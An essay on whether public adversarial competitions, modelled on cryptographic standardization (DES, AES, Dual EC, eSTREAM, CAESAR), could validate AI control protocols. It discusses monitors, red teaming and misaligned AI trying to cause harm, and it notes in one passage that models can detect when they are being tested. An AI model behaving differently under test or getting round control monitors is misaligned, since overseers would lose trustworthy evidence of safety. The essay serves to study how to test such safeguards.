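# Open adversarial competitions as a way to validate AI control protocols

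## Two ways to test a defence: by its designers or by everyone

A public attack period is a stretch of time in which anyone may try to defeat a published design, with the results open to all. Cryptographers, who design and study methods of secret communication, have used such periods since the late 1990s to choose the methods that protect bank transfers and web traffic. The other way to test a defence is designer-run red teaming: the builders attack it themselves or commission others to do so, on terms that the builders set. (A red team is the group that plays the attacker.)

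AI safety researchers now have their own defences to test. They are developing control protocols, which are meant to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. Cryptographers have decades of experience, some of it painful, with letting strangers test their defences. That experience is hard to understand without knowing what a cipher is and what it means to break one.

### Ciphers, security levels and breaks

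A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back again using a key, which is secret information that the sender and receiver share. In Julius Caesar's cipher, the method is to move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the key is that number. Only 25 keys change the message, so an eavesdropper can try them all in a few minutes.

Replacing each letter according to a scrambled alphabet gives far more keys, about 4 × 10^26. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 13 million years to try them all. The cipher is still weak, because encryption doesn't hide how often each letter appears. If E is the most common letter in the message, whatever stands for E will be the most common letter in the encrypted text, and someone with patience can work out the key by hand from letter counts. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs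 broke the classical ciphers with methods like this one in an 1883 treatise, which Gantmann and Akhawe still recommend as a readable primer in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*.

So the number of keys sets only an upper limit on a cipher's strength. Cryptographers measure that strength by its security level, the estimated number of operations the best attack needs, written as a power of two. A modern cipher with a key of 128 binary digits has 2^128 possible keys, roughly 3.4 × 10^38. If no attack is faster than trying them one after another, its security level is about 2^128, and the machine that tries a trillion keys a second would need close to a billion times the age of the universe. Lowering the exponent by one halves the work, and at 2^60 the same machine would finish in 13 days.

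A break is an attack that defeats a scheme with less computation than its designers claimed any attack would need. Suppose the designers claim 2^128 operations and somebody finds an attack that takes 2^100. A machine doing a trillion operations per second would still need about 40 billion years to carry it out, so nobody's messages are in danger. The attack still counts as a break because the designers' claim was wrong by a factor of about 270 million, and because attacks tend to get better once somebody has found the first one. Other breaks run on a laptop over a weekend. Since the same word covers both, it helps to check how much computation a reported break requires.

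A cipher might resist an eavesdropper who sees only encrypted text but fail against one who also has a few of the original messages. Designers therefore have to state what they assume the attacker can see and do, and what would count as a successful attack. Otherwise, critics and designers can argue indefinitely about whether an attack broke the defence.

### Why trust rests on failed attacks

One kind of cipher does have a complete proof of security. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that if the key is random, as long as the message and never used twice, the encrypted text reveals nothing about the content. Few people can use such a cipher, because they would first have to secretly deliver a key as long as all their future messages combined.

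Practical ciphers use a short key for many messages, so calling one secure means claiming that no algorithm, including any not yet discovered, can find the key much faster than trying every possible key. Mathematicians do not know how to prove such claims. Checking a guessed key against a known message is quick. If every problem with quickly checkable answers also had a quick solution, finding the key would be quick too. A general proof that ciphers resist all quick attacks would therefore also settle the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

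Cryptographers publish security proofs, but these are conditional. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs most of the big cryptographic competitions, considers them useful but does not require them. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (NIST, 2016) explains that such a proof usually rests on assumptions about a scheme's basic components and on a particular threat model, which describes what the attacker can do. Reviewers have to check both along with the proof. A proof usefully narrows what remains in doubt, but somebody still has to attack the components.

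The remaining evidence is the record of attempts to break the defence. Cryptographers gain confidence when enough time has passed and enough people have tried, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*. The mathematician Jeffrey Hoffstein adds in the article that somebody may still turn up tomorrow with a new algorithm. The weight of this evidence depends almost entirely on who was trying, how long they kept at it and how much they knew about the design.

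Kerckhoffs had already dealt with the last of these. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form of his rule, which is that the security of a system must lie only in the choice of its keys, and everything else, including the algorithm, should count as public knowledge. Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". Sooner or later the enemy gets hold of the system, and *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a university textbook, lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering among the ways this happens. Users can replace a leaked key, but if security depended on keeping the method secret, a leak means starting again. Kerckhoffs asked for replaceable keys in the next of his six requirements, and Gantmann and Akhawe think people too often forget that half of the idea.

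Kerckhoffs's principle tells designers to assume that the enemy has the design, but an army could follow this principle and still keep its cipher secret. The argument for publishing the design is that outsiders need to read it before they can attack it. Kerckhoffs did at least favour openness about attacks. He wrote that he was not "acting like a bad citizen" by exposing the weakness of existing ciphers, because foreign enemies might otherwise be the ones to exploit it, and he blamed the poor state of military cryptography on officers who had never learned to break ciphers.

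The best-known answer to who should try to break a defence comes from the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier: "Anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break." In *Schneier's Law*, he traces the idea to Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 that many people with a slight knowledge of ciphers feel sure they can build an unbreakable one. Schneier objects specifically to designers offering their own failure to break a system as evidence that it is secure.

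Designers' failure to break their own defence is poor evidence that it is secure, even when they are skilled. Competent designers fix every flaw they can see before showing the work to anyone, so the flaws that remain are ones they could not see, and their further attacks will tend to miss them too. Colleagues who share their assumptions are a better test, though probably not by as much as one would hope.

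A short review by a competent outsider helps, but less than it seems to. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, an essay on Schneier's website, describes a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own cipher. The consultants broke it in a day. He fixed it, and they broke the new version in two days. If a later version had held out for a week and the consultants had stopped there, the cipher would have "passed review", but the client would have had very little reason to trust it. According to the essay, most designs that survive a short review never get another one. Schneier recommends years of analysis by the best cryptographers available.

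How far this applies beyond ciphers is debatable. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken*, an entry on a website that covered AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), applies Schneier's standard to that field, arguing that people who want to show competence should start by exposing flaws in existing proposals. A commenter objected that "we couldn't break it" is the best result one can hope for with ciphers, but that one can say much more in most other areas, including the rest of cryptography. The objection seems right in that a long record of failed attacks matters less when a defence comes with a solid argument for why it works. But it applies to control protocols only to the extent that such arguments exist for them.

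### Control protocols and their tests

A control protocol is a set of measures around an AI system, such as monitoring, restrictions on what the system may do, and human review, meant to prevent harm even if the system tries to cause it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a general safety paper from Google DeepMind, similarly defines AI control as safeguards that hold even if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers did not intend. Most other safety work aims to produce a system that does not try to cause harm. The monitor is the part of a control protocol, usually another AI model, that checks actions or outputs and flags suspicious ones so that a person or a program can step in before damage occurs.

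Published tests of control protocols have mostly pitted a designer's team against a red team chosen for the same study.

Designers have decent reasons to test a defence with their own red team. A red team inside the study can have full access to the system and start at once, and nobody has to publish instructions for getting round a safeguard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes red-teaming methods as effective at identifying vulnerabilities, but notes that red teams sometimes fail to identify them. If the designers' red team finds a flaw, the flaw is real whoever paid for the search. If the team finds nothing, that result is only as good as the team, and the designers picked the team, the time limit and the definition of success.

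Tests of AI systems are also harder to trust than tests of ciphers because AI models can now often detect that they are being tested, as Casper and Mindermann report. A cipher computes the same function whether or not anyone is studying it. A clean result from one small study of an AI system therefore deserves even less weight than the equivalent result for a cipher, though more attackers would not obviously solve this problem.

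### The stages of a standardization competition

Cryptographers' most elaborate answer to Schneier's problem is the standardization competition. Many designs enter, the public attacks them, and the organisers narrow the field over several rounds until they choose a standard. The best-known example produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that wireless networks and secure web connections commonly use. NIST describes how a typical competition runs.

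NIST begins with a public discussion, online and in workshops, about whether a new algorithm is needed and what it should do, and publishes draft criteria for comment. A second official notice then sets the submission requirements, the schedule and the selection criteria. Researchers anywhere may enter. NIST asks for a precise, formal statement of each design's security claims, plus any proofs the designers have. Precise claims let an outsider show that a design has failed without needing the designer's agreement. The winners must give up intellectual property claims so that everyone can use the result without royalties.

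Anyone may then publish cryptanalysis, the study of how to defeat ciphers and other cryptographic schemes, and each round has a conference where researchers present attacks, proofs and speed measurements. Entrants often attack each other's designs, since they have the skill and an obvious motive. After each round, NIST announces which candidates continue and publishes a report giving its reasons. NIST narrows the list partly because there are few good cryptanalysts, and a shorter list lets them concentrate on the designs most likely to end up in use. About five candidates usually reach the last round.

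NIST makes the final choice itself, using its own analysis as well as the public's, and writes a report to justify it. It then proposes the winner as a new federal standard, publishing a draft for at least 90 days of public comment, and commits to posting the comments and responding to them publicly. Once the standard is in force, NIST reviews it at least every five years, sooner if problems appear, and may renew, update or withdraw it. NIST also encourages researchers to keep looking for weaknesses for as long as an algorithm is in use.

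NIST acknowledges that competitions are slow and expensive. They are one of several ways it develops standards, and it prefers to adopt an existing standard if there is a good one. It considers competitions mainly when experts have not yet agreed on the best approach, and thinks they work best when a design needs a lot of new cryptanalysis.

Control protocols seem to fit that description, because the field is young and few outsiders have attacked any particular design for long. Organisers of prize competitions have already invited the public to attack AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. But a cipher stays fixed while people study it for years, whereas a control protocol surrounds a model that its developer may replace within months. Should control protocols go through a similar process anyway, and how much of it would still apply?

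## DES and AES: from a closed process to a public competition

Before AES, NIST had chosen one other cipher for public use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It adopted DES in the 1970s, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), through a process that left many cryptographers suspicious for decades. NBS asked the public for designs, much as NIST later did for AES, but a company and an intelligence agency did most of the important work in private.

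### How NBS chose DES

In 1968 NBS began studying how the US government should protect its computer data, and decided that all agencies should use one encryption method for unclassified information. Hardly anyone outside governments knew how to design or break a serious cipher, so NBS asked the National Security Agency (NSA) for help. The NSA protects the US government's communications and also intercepts and decodes other people's, so it had conflicting interests in a public cipher.

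NBS published a call for algorithms in May 1973, received few responses and issued a second call in August 1974, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978). IBM answered with a modified version of Lucifer, a cipher by its researcher Horst Feistel. IBM had started adapting Lucifer for banking after Lloyds Bank asked in 1971 how to secure its cash machines. NBS consulted the NSA, judged IBM's design the best and decided to make it the standard. *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024), a survey by a cryptographer who has entered and run such contests, counts DES as the first cryptographic competition, but NBS let only one design into it.

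The public learned much more about the NSA's role three decades later, from a top-secret internal agency history by Thomas R. Johnson. The National Security Archive (2008), a non-profit that files declassification requests, published parts of it, and the government released more in 2013.

According to Johnson, NSA officials disagreed about whether to help NBS. A good public cipher could protect foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the agency wanted to read. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting large amounts of information from the telephone calls of the US government and defence companies. The officials who cared more about protecting American communications won, and the debate moved on to what Johnson calls "minimizing the damage". A single influential standard might drive competing ciphers off the market, leaving the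 NSA fewer to worry about. Officials also asked whether a standard could resist everything except a massive search through the keys, yet be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature" by expensive means.

The first designs NBS received were disappointing, and the NSA started work on a cipher of its own. Then Howard Rosenblum, one of the NSA's deputy directors, found out that Walter Tuchman's group at IBM was modifying Lucifer. The NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work with it on the design. It helped IBM strengthen the S-boxes, tables that the cipher uses to replace small groups of bits with others, but it also pushed for a weaker key. It tried to get IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

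The compromise removed eight bits from the 64-bit key, which cut the number of keys in an exhaustive search by a factor of 2^8, or 256. The NSA's preferred length of 48 bits would have cut it by another factor of 256. A machine that tries a trillion keys a second, far faster than anything available in the 1970s, needs about seven months to try all the 64-bit keys, 20 hours for the 56-bit keys, and less than five minutes for the 48-bit keys.

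Bernstein concludes from the history that the NSA set out to make DES breakable and had considerable success. Johnson makes a slightly weaker claim, presenting the aim as a question that officials debated, but it is hard to see why else the agency would have pushed for 48 bits. Bernstein also notes that nobody in Johnson's account seems to have considered that the Soviet Union might be able to break whatever the NSA could.

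### Denials and objections

Tuchman told an interviewer in 1978 that IBM had developed the algorithm entirely with its own people. "The NSA did not dictate a single wire!" he said, in a passage that Bernstein reprints. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, called the allegation of tampering "totally false" in a public speech the following year. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had already investigated and concluded that "NSA did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way".

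The Senate staff disclosed that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. A careful reader in 1978 could therefore have known that the agency had influenced the key length, but not that it had wanted an even shorter key, that Tuchman had worked jointly with it, or that its officials had discussed keeping the cipher breakable. IBM explained the missing eight bits differently, saying that its own engineers had wanted them for detecting errors.

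The denials seem to have been accurate about the critics' main worry, a trapdoor. Many suspected that DES had a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages without searching through the keys. IBM added to the suspicion by refusing to share all its design criteria, explaining that the NSA had asked it not to discuss some of the test findings publicly.

A better explanation for the secrecy emerged much later, after academic researchers published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful new method of attack that worked less well on DES than on many of its variants. Don Coppersmith of IBM then revealed that the designers had known about the method all along and had built DES to resist it, so the secret changes to the S-boxes had made the cipher stronger. In a 2014 review for NIST, Steven Lipner, a Microsoft security manager, wrote that the earlier Lucifer had a 128-bit key but an effective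 strength of well under 56 bits against anyone who knew the method.

The real weakness was the key length, which anyone could see. At an NBS workshop in August 1976, participants estimated the cost of building a machine that could try every key. Most suggested $10 million to $12 million, with two to ten years to build it and another six months to ten years to try all the keys. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try them all in a day. NBS officials said their existing computers would need 17,000 years.

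Whitfield Diffie of Stanford, a critic of DES, proposed a version with a longer key at an NBS workshop that year. Representatives of two electronics manufacturers objected that the change might delay production by one to two years. That was a poor reason to accept a weaker cipher, given that NIST did not withdraw DES until 2005. A second workshop, recorded for NBS by Branstad, Gait and Katzke, followed in September 1976. Its participants examined the mathematics of the algorithm and found it sound.

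DES took effect in July 1977 with its 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a DES-encrypted message in 56 hours with a $250,000 machine.

Experts still disagree a little about whether there was a legitimate reason for the short key. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in the same 2014 review as Lipner, knew of no technical reason to go from 64 bits to 56, since the cipher would have run just as fast with the longer key. Lipner, who was comparing DES with the 128-bit Lucifer, thought a shorter key had at least made the cipher easier to build into the chips of the time.

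DES therefore complicates the claim that closed development simply produces bad ciphers. A small group of experts working in secret protected it against an attack that no outsider could have tested for. Before the standard took effect, outsiders found the flaw that eventually made DES obsolete, but their objection failed because NBS was free to ignore it.

### The AES competition

NIST began work on replacing DES in 1997. The dates below come from NIST's *AES Development* and from *AES*, a page on cr.yp.to's cryptographic competitions website.

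| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 January 1997 | NIST announces the project and asks for comments |
| 15 April 1997 | Public workshop on criteria and submission requirements |
| 12 September 1997 | Formal call for algorithms |
| 15 June 1998 | Deadline for submissions |
| 20 August 1998 | First conference, where NIST presents 15 candidates |
| 22–23 March 1999 | Second conference |
| 15 April 1999 | First comment period closes |
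| 9 August 1999 | NIST names five finalists |
| 13–14 April 2000 | Third conference, in New York |
| 15 May 2000 | Second comment period closes |
| 2 October 2000 | NIST selects Rijndael |
| 28 February 2001 | NIST opens the draft standard to 90 days of comments |
| 26 November 2001 | NIST publishes the final standard |

The call for candidates settled, before anyone submitted a design, the issue of key length that had persisted with DES. Every candidate had to support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and even the shortest had 2^72 times as many possible values as a DES key. Candidates also had to encrypt data in 128-bit blocks, and the winner had to be unclassified, public and royalty-free worldwide.

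NIST listed security as the most important criterion. It would compare the candidates' actual security, test how distinguishable their output was from a random permutation of the input, and examine the mathematics behind each design. It also promised to consider any attack showing that a cipher was weaker than its submitter claimed. The next criterion was cost, which included licensing, speed and memory use. The last group covered flexibility, simplicity and suitability for both hardware and software.

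The 15 candidates came from companies and universities in 12 countries. Within a year, cryptanalysts had publicly broken five of them, by Bernstein's count. The designers had presumably all tried to break their own ciphers before submitting them, and many were professionals, so these breaks are good evidence for Schneier's point about designers who test their own work. The count doesn't show how many of the other ten had flaws that take longer to find.

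The five finalists were MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. Their designers included some of the best codebreakers outside government. Eli Biham, one of the inventors of differential cryptanalysis, worked on Serpent. Coppersmith was on IBM's MARS team and Schneier was on the Twofish team. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed Rijndael.

*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, by Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), is NIST's own account of its decision and documents the second round well. Researchers submitted 37 papers for the third conference, and NIST posted them all online several weeks in advance so that people could prepare. The formal programme included 24 of them. NIST also published the 136 sets of public comments it received on the finalists and ran an online forum where anyone could discuss new results. Its staff tested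 the speed of the submitted programs and ran statistical tests on the ciphers' output. The NSA also studied the candidates and told NIST that the five finalists were appropriate choices, and nobody complained about the NSA's role this time.

Attendees at the third conference debated whether to choose a single cipher or several. Supporters of several winners worried about how much data would be at risk if everyone used the same cipher and somebody broke it. Opponents replied that multiple winners would make products more expensive and less compatible, and that the public might wonder whether NIST trusted any of its choices. The great majority of attendees raised their hands for a single winner. NIST agreed, partly because other approved ciphers, such as a strengthened form of DES, would remain available as a fallback.

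NIST's selection team considered scoring the finalists numerically but decided against it because too many criteria were subjective and commenters had never agreed on how to weight them. Nechvatal and colleagues also report a concern that a scoring system introduced without much public discussion would look unfair. The team instead made an overall judgement and explained it in writing.

That judgement is open to criticism. All five finalists scramble the data by repeating a basic operation, and each repetition is called a round. Cryptanalysts usually start by attacking versions with fewer rounds, and a cipher's security margin is the number of rounds it has beyond those the best known attack can break. Serpent had 32 rounds, and Rijndael had between 10 and 14 depending on the key length. NIST described Serpent's margin as "high" and Rijndael's as "adequate". Bernstein points out that NIST's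 only complaints about Serpent concerned performance, although security was supposed to come first.

The speed measurements behind that choice were also less reliable than they looked. Biham reported that Rijndael took 1,276 processor cycles to encrypt a block on a Pentium chip, while a group that included several of Twofish's designers got it down to 320 on the same kind of chip, most likely through better programming. Researchers found faster ways to run Serpent as well, but NIST declined to list those speeds because the programs came from about 1,000 hours of automated searching and might not carry over to other machines. A few dozen computers could have done that searching in a day or two, which is little work for a cipher that billions of people would use. Comparing the ciphers at equal security margins would also have narrowed the speed gap between Serpent and Rijndael considerably,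 because Serpent could have dropped many of its rounds.

A public competition mostly provides evidence about which designs are broken and leaves the organiser a lot of freedom to choose among the rest. None of this means that Rijndael was a bad choice.

### What the competition missed

A timing attack measures how long a device takes to encrypt something and uses small differences to work out the key. Cryptographers knew about such attacks in the 1990s, and NIST considered them in its evaluation. Fast software versions of Rijndael look up values in tables, at positions that depend on the secret key. Both NIST and Rijndael's designers wrongly described table lookups as "not vulnerable to timing attacks".

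The claim overlooked the cache, a small, fast memory where processors commonly keep recently used data. Looking up a value takes less time if it is already in the cache, so the timing can reveal which positions the program has used, and thus something about the key. Bernstein published an attack of this kind in 2005. Mouha (2021), in *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, a report for NIST, notes that it can recover the key from a vulnerable program in minutes, whereas the best direct attack on the cipher takes about as long as trying all 2^128 keys.

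Adding rounds to the cipher would not have helped, because the lookups leak the information. Engineers eventually wrote programs that avoid the leak, and Intel added special AES instructions to its processors largely for this reason, but Bernstein reports that timing attacks still cause problems. The process had correctly identified timing attacks as a threat, but accepted a general statement about them that nobody had tested well enough on real machines. Cryptanalysts had been busy attacking the algorithms, which the competition had asked them to compare.

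Another complaint was that NIST allowed too little time to study the finalists. The final comment period closed nine months after NIST named them, and NIST chose the winner less than five months later. Cryptographers from NESSIE, an EU-funded research project to evaluate ciphers, told NIST that the effort spent on the finalists' security had been "very limited", and compared it with the 17 person-years that IBM had spent on DES.

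The comparison is fair as a warning, but it is unclear how much can be concluded from it. Nobody seems to have measured the hours spent attacking the AES finalists, and 37 conference papers could represent anything from a few person-years to dozens. Many of the papers dealt with speed and hardware, so counting all 37 would overstate the security work. IBM's designers also spent their years on a single cipher of their own, with help from the NSA. Their work produced S-boxes that withstood an attack the public had not yet discovered, but it could not reassure outsiders about the key length.

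Still, the complaint exposes a weakness in the usual argument for public testing. Allowing anyone to attack does not mean that many people will, and those who do have to divide their time among all the candidates, usually without pay. A company that assigns a team to one design for several years may examine it more thoroughly than the public does in a few months. Later competitions differed on how long the public attack period should last.

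### AES two decades later

By 2020 NIST's testing programme had validated more than 5,700 AES implementations, and Mouha cites an estimate that the standard has produced over $250 billion in economic benefits. Because so much depends on AES, researchers have had a strong reason to keep attacking it.

Mouha went through the published attacks for NIST in 2021, and his main finding was that AES "has not been found to be significantly weaker than expected" after two decades. When NIST chose Rijndael, the best attacks on the version with 128-bit keys reached six or seven of its 10 rounds. In 2021 they still reached seven, if one sets aside methods that are only slightly faster than trying every key. Even the seven-round attack needs 2^97 known pairs of original and encrypted blocks, far more data than anyone will ever encrypt with one key. The margin is three or four rounds, depending on the key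 length, and Mouha considered it probably still sufficient if future attacks took away one more. (A 2026 result on AES with fewer rounds came after his review.)

Researchers have broken all three versions of AES under the strict definition of a break, which counts any attack faster than trying every key. One attack on the full 128-bit version takes about 2^126.2 operations instead of 2^128, a three- to fourfold speedup that makes no practical difference.

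A stronger attack breaks the full version with 256-bit keys in about 2^99.5 operations. It works only if the attacker can obtain messages encrypted under several keys that are related in a known mathematical way. Properly generated keys are random and have no such relation, so the attack doesn't threaten users whose software generates keys correctly. But a designer who claimed that 256-bit AES behaves like an ideal cipher under all conditions would be wrong by a very large factor.

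AES's good record also calls for some caution as evidence for competitions, because it is the record of one winner, and Serpent or Twofish might have lasted just as well. NIST's process clearly did not select a bad cipher, but the same cannot be said of its next important case.

### Dual EC: a standard without a competition

Encryption programs generate their secret keys from random numbers. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys, and then even a perfect cipher offers no protection. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating such numbers. One of them was Dual EC, which the NSA had supplied.

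Dual EC relies on two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. The generator updates a secret internal number using P and produces its output using Q. If P and Q are chosen at random, nobody should be able to work out the internal number from the output. But whoever picks both points, which in this case was the NSA, can arrange a hidden relation between them. With that relation and a small amount of output, they can calculate the next internal number and predict all later output.

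No competition preceded Dual EC. It came from a project of X9, a private committee for financial industry standards. The project started in 1998 and added the NSA's generator in 2003. NIST and the NSA worked on that project and on NIST's own version at the same time, with the same authors. Outsiders had to pay to read X9's standards, which kept many potential critics away. In his 2014 assessment for NIST, Felten observes that such committees run on compromise and often accept a proposal that has one determined supporter and "seems harmless". NIST then adopted too much of the result without checking it. It had no expert on elliptic curves at the time and relied on the NSA, which had many.

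Researchers found the problems anyway. Members of the X9 group learned of the possible trapdoor in 2005. In early 2006 two independent studies, one by Gjøsteen and the other by Schoenmakers and Sidorenko, showed that the output was slightly biased, which fails the most basic requirement for a random number generator (cr.yp.to blog, 2014). Discarding more of the output bits would have both removed the bias and made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA told NIST that no such change was necessary, and NIST accepted this.

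NIST added an optional procedure for users to generate their own P and Q verifiably. But it recommended the NSA's points, and products had to include them to be officially validated. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), a talk by a NIST cryptographer, reports that nobody seems ever to have used the alternative. NIST left the design alone because the Defense Department was already using it and a trapdoor seemed unlikely. When Schneier publicly said in 2007 that there might be a trapdoor, NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret relation and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

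NIST reversed its position and advised everyone to stop using Dual EC in September 2013, after documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. By then, more than 50 validated products or components contained Dual EC, and some versions of a widely sold encryption library from the company RSA used it by default. NIST later removed Dual EC from the standard.

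It is not certain that the NSA built in a trapdoor. Felten considered it "highly likely", while Lipner, who had heard the same presentations from NIST staff, saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately tried to undermine the algorithm. Which of them is right hardly matters for how to run a standards process. A NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency had asked whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardize an algorithm that could have one.

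Felten's and Lipner's assessments appear in the July 2014 report of NIST's main outside advisory committee. The committee strongly encouraged NIST to develop standards through open competitions "where appropriate". It also told NIST to hire more cryptographers and to make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet's basic protocols, cited AES as a prime example of an open and transparent process, and Lipner called the NIST competitions examples of best practice. Neither judgement was based on a close examination. Lipner explains that NIST's briefings skipped the competitions because time was short and nobody was complaining about them.

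NIST adopted the recommendations when it revised its procedures in 2016. Kelsey had warned a year earlier that procedural changes might help but were "mostly" not enough. He put more hope in NIST having its own experts, a different relationship with the NSA and a different culture, including awareness that well-funded attackers might target the standards process itself.

### When someone wants a weak result

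A competition would probably have stopped Dual EC, but openness alone would not have. The flaws were public within months of the standard's publication, yet Dual EC stayed in it for another seven years. In a competition, rival designers would have had an interest in publicising the flaws, and a demonstrated flaw would normally have been grounds for elimination. The actual process favoured the NSA, which only had to persuade NIST to leave the standard unchanged, while critics had to get Dual EC removed.

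Competition rules can also make it harder to hide a weakness in a design. Felten suggested that NIST could have generated P and Q itself in a public ceremony, so that everyone could see that nobody had chosen them for a purpose. Lipner wanted to ban constants whose origin nobody can explain. Bernstein, who organised the later CAESAR competition, required designers to analyse how someone could hide a weakness in their cipher and to declare that they had not hidden one. A dishonest designer can lie in the declaration, but will find it harder to invent a convincing reason for every choice.

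These rules work much less well against a participant who knows more than the public. Several NIST standards use elliptic curves that the NSA generated from starting values it chose, by a procedure that supposedly made the curves random. Felten explains that this gives limited assurance, because if the NSA knew of a weakness affecting one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million starting values until it found a weak curve, and the result would have passed every public check. There is no evidence that it did, and NIST staff replied that researchers still know of no large enough class of weak curves. But such gaps in knowledge have existed before. The designers of DES understood differential cryptanalysis long before academics published it. They used that knowledge to strengthen the cipher, but outsiders at the time could not have told if they had used it to weaken it.

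Banning known adversaries from taking part would not solve this either. Bernstein points out that the NSA can secretly hire consultants to enter a competition and argue for weak designs, and the consultants can deny the connection.

An open process protects least against the organiser's decisions. The organiser sets what counts as secure enough and can choose a faster design over one with a larger security margin. The public can object, as it did in 1976, and a published record makes a bad decision embarrassing. AES has not been broken as DES was, partly because NIST asked for long keys from the start. Public cryptanalysis would not have lengthened the keys if NIST had asked for 56 bits again.

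The organiser of a competition for control protocols will have similar power. An AI developer running one would have a commercial interest in protocols that are cheap and rarely interrupt the model's work. It could publish every design and every attack and still end up with weak protection if it set a low limit on how many actions humans may review or defined harm too narrowly. Outsiders would need a say in those rules before the attacks begin.

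## eSTREAM and CAESAR: how long a public attack period must last

NIST chose AES 28 months after the submission deadline, which some cryptographers considered too fast. Two later competitions outside NIST took longer. eSTREAM, a European research project, examined its candidates for 36 months and still recommended a cipher that it had to withdraw five months later. CAESAR, which Bernstein organised, took 59 months to select six ciphers, and by January 2024 nobody had publicly broken any of them.

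Two competitions are too few to show that three years is too short and five years is enough. The length of an attack period also doesn't account for how many people were attacking or how many designs they had to cover.

### eSTREAM

eSTREAM looked for new stream ciphers. A stream cipher stretches a short key into a long sequence of random-looking bits, called the keystream, and combines it with the message bit by bit. AES can do the same job, so the organisers wanted ciphers that beat it in one of two settings: fast encryption in software, with 128-bit keys, or encryption on very limited devices such as radio tags, with 80-bit keys.

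Designers submitted 34 ciphers to eSTREAM in 2005. The committee reduced the list in stages and recommended eight in April 2008. In its final report, *The eSTREAM Portfolio* (Babbage, De Cannière and colleagues, 2008), the committee preferred not to call them "winners". It described all eight as relatively immature, warned that more analysis might "change the picture dramatically", and left others to decide when the ciphers were ready for use.

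One of the eight was F-FCSR-H, a cipher for small devices. The committee liked its speed and "the lack of results against the cipher". Nobody had found an attack on Trivium, another of the eight, but the committee said its simple design had inspired many people to try. It made no such remark about F-FCSR-H, and there is some reason to think that fewer people had tried to attack it. In the second phase, the organisers had encouraged cryptanalysts to concentrate on 10 of the 27 remaining ciphers, and F-FCSR was not among them. Attendees at a 2008 workshop rated the finalists from −5 to 5. They gave Trivium 4.35 and F-FCSR-H 0.52, which was still the third-highest score among the eight hardware finalists.

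Hell and Johansson published the attack in *Breaking the F-FCSR-H Stream Cipher in Real Time*. F-FCSR-H produces its keystream from two registers, rows of bits that change at every step. The output is a simple linear function of the main register, so the cipher's strength depends on the second register, which holds carries like those in ordinary addition. Hell and Johansson noticed that all the carries share one input. Each time that input is 0, about half of the carries that are 1 become 0. After the input has been 0 for several steps in a row, hardly any carries are still 1, and the output briefly follows equations that a computer can easily solve.

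Such runs happen often enough that an attacker needs only about 13 megabytes of keystream. The attack took seconds on a single PC and worked for all 5,000 random keys that Hell and Johansson tried. Testing all 2^80 keys would take about 38,000 years at a trillion keys per second.

Hell and Johansson wrote that after the crucial observation the attack "looks almost trivial", although their first version failed and needed a small change. The cipher's core had not changed since its designers first proposed it. Earlier cryptanalysts had attacked the start-up procedure, which the designers then repaired. Johansson had co-written the report that recommended the cipher, so at least one person with the skill to break it had looked at it during the competition without seeing the flaw.

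*The eSTREAM Portfolio (rev. 1)* (Babbage, De Cannière et al., September 2008) removed F-FCSR-H and kept the other seven ciphers. The committee had promised to update its list as circumstances required, and it did so quickly. It had also advised patience, so the mistake of selecting F-FCSR-H probably did much less damage than it would have in a binding standard.

### CAESAR

CAESAR was a competition to select authenticated ciphers, which hide a message and let the receiver detect whether anyone has altered it. Bernstein announced it at the beginning of 2013 with a tentative timetable of one year for designers to prepare and four years for analysis. Designers and then cryptanalysts asked for more time, and the competition took a year longer than planned.

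The rules required the selection committee to base its decisions on published analyses. Designers who disagreed with an analysis had to respond promptly and publicly, and could expect to be disqualified if they lobbied committee members privately. Every designer also had to submit an analysis of possible hidden weaknesses.

Seventeen experts stayed on the committee to the end, with Bernstein as non-voting secretary. He had promised them that they would only have to choose ciphers and cite other people's analyses, not publish their own. He explains that an expert may privately give an unbroken cipher a 60% chance of being secure, but will not want to publish that estimate and face complaints if the cipher is later broken.

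That is understandable, but it weakens the rule about published analyses. Bernstein recruited these people for their ability to make "judgment calls beyond published analyses", and outsiders cannot check a judgement that nobody has written down. CAESAR was more open about the evidence than most selection processes, but not much more open about how the committee weighed it.

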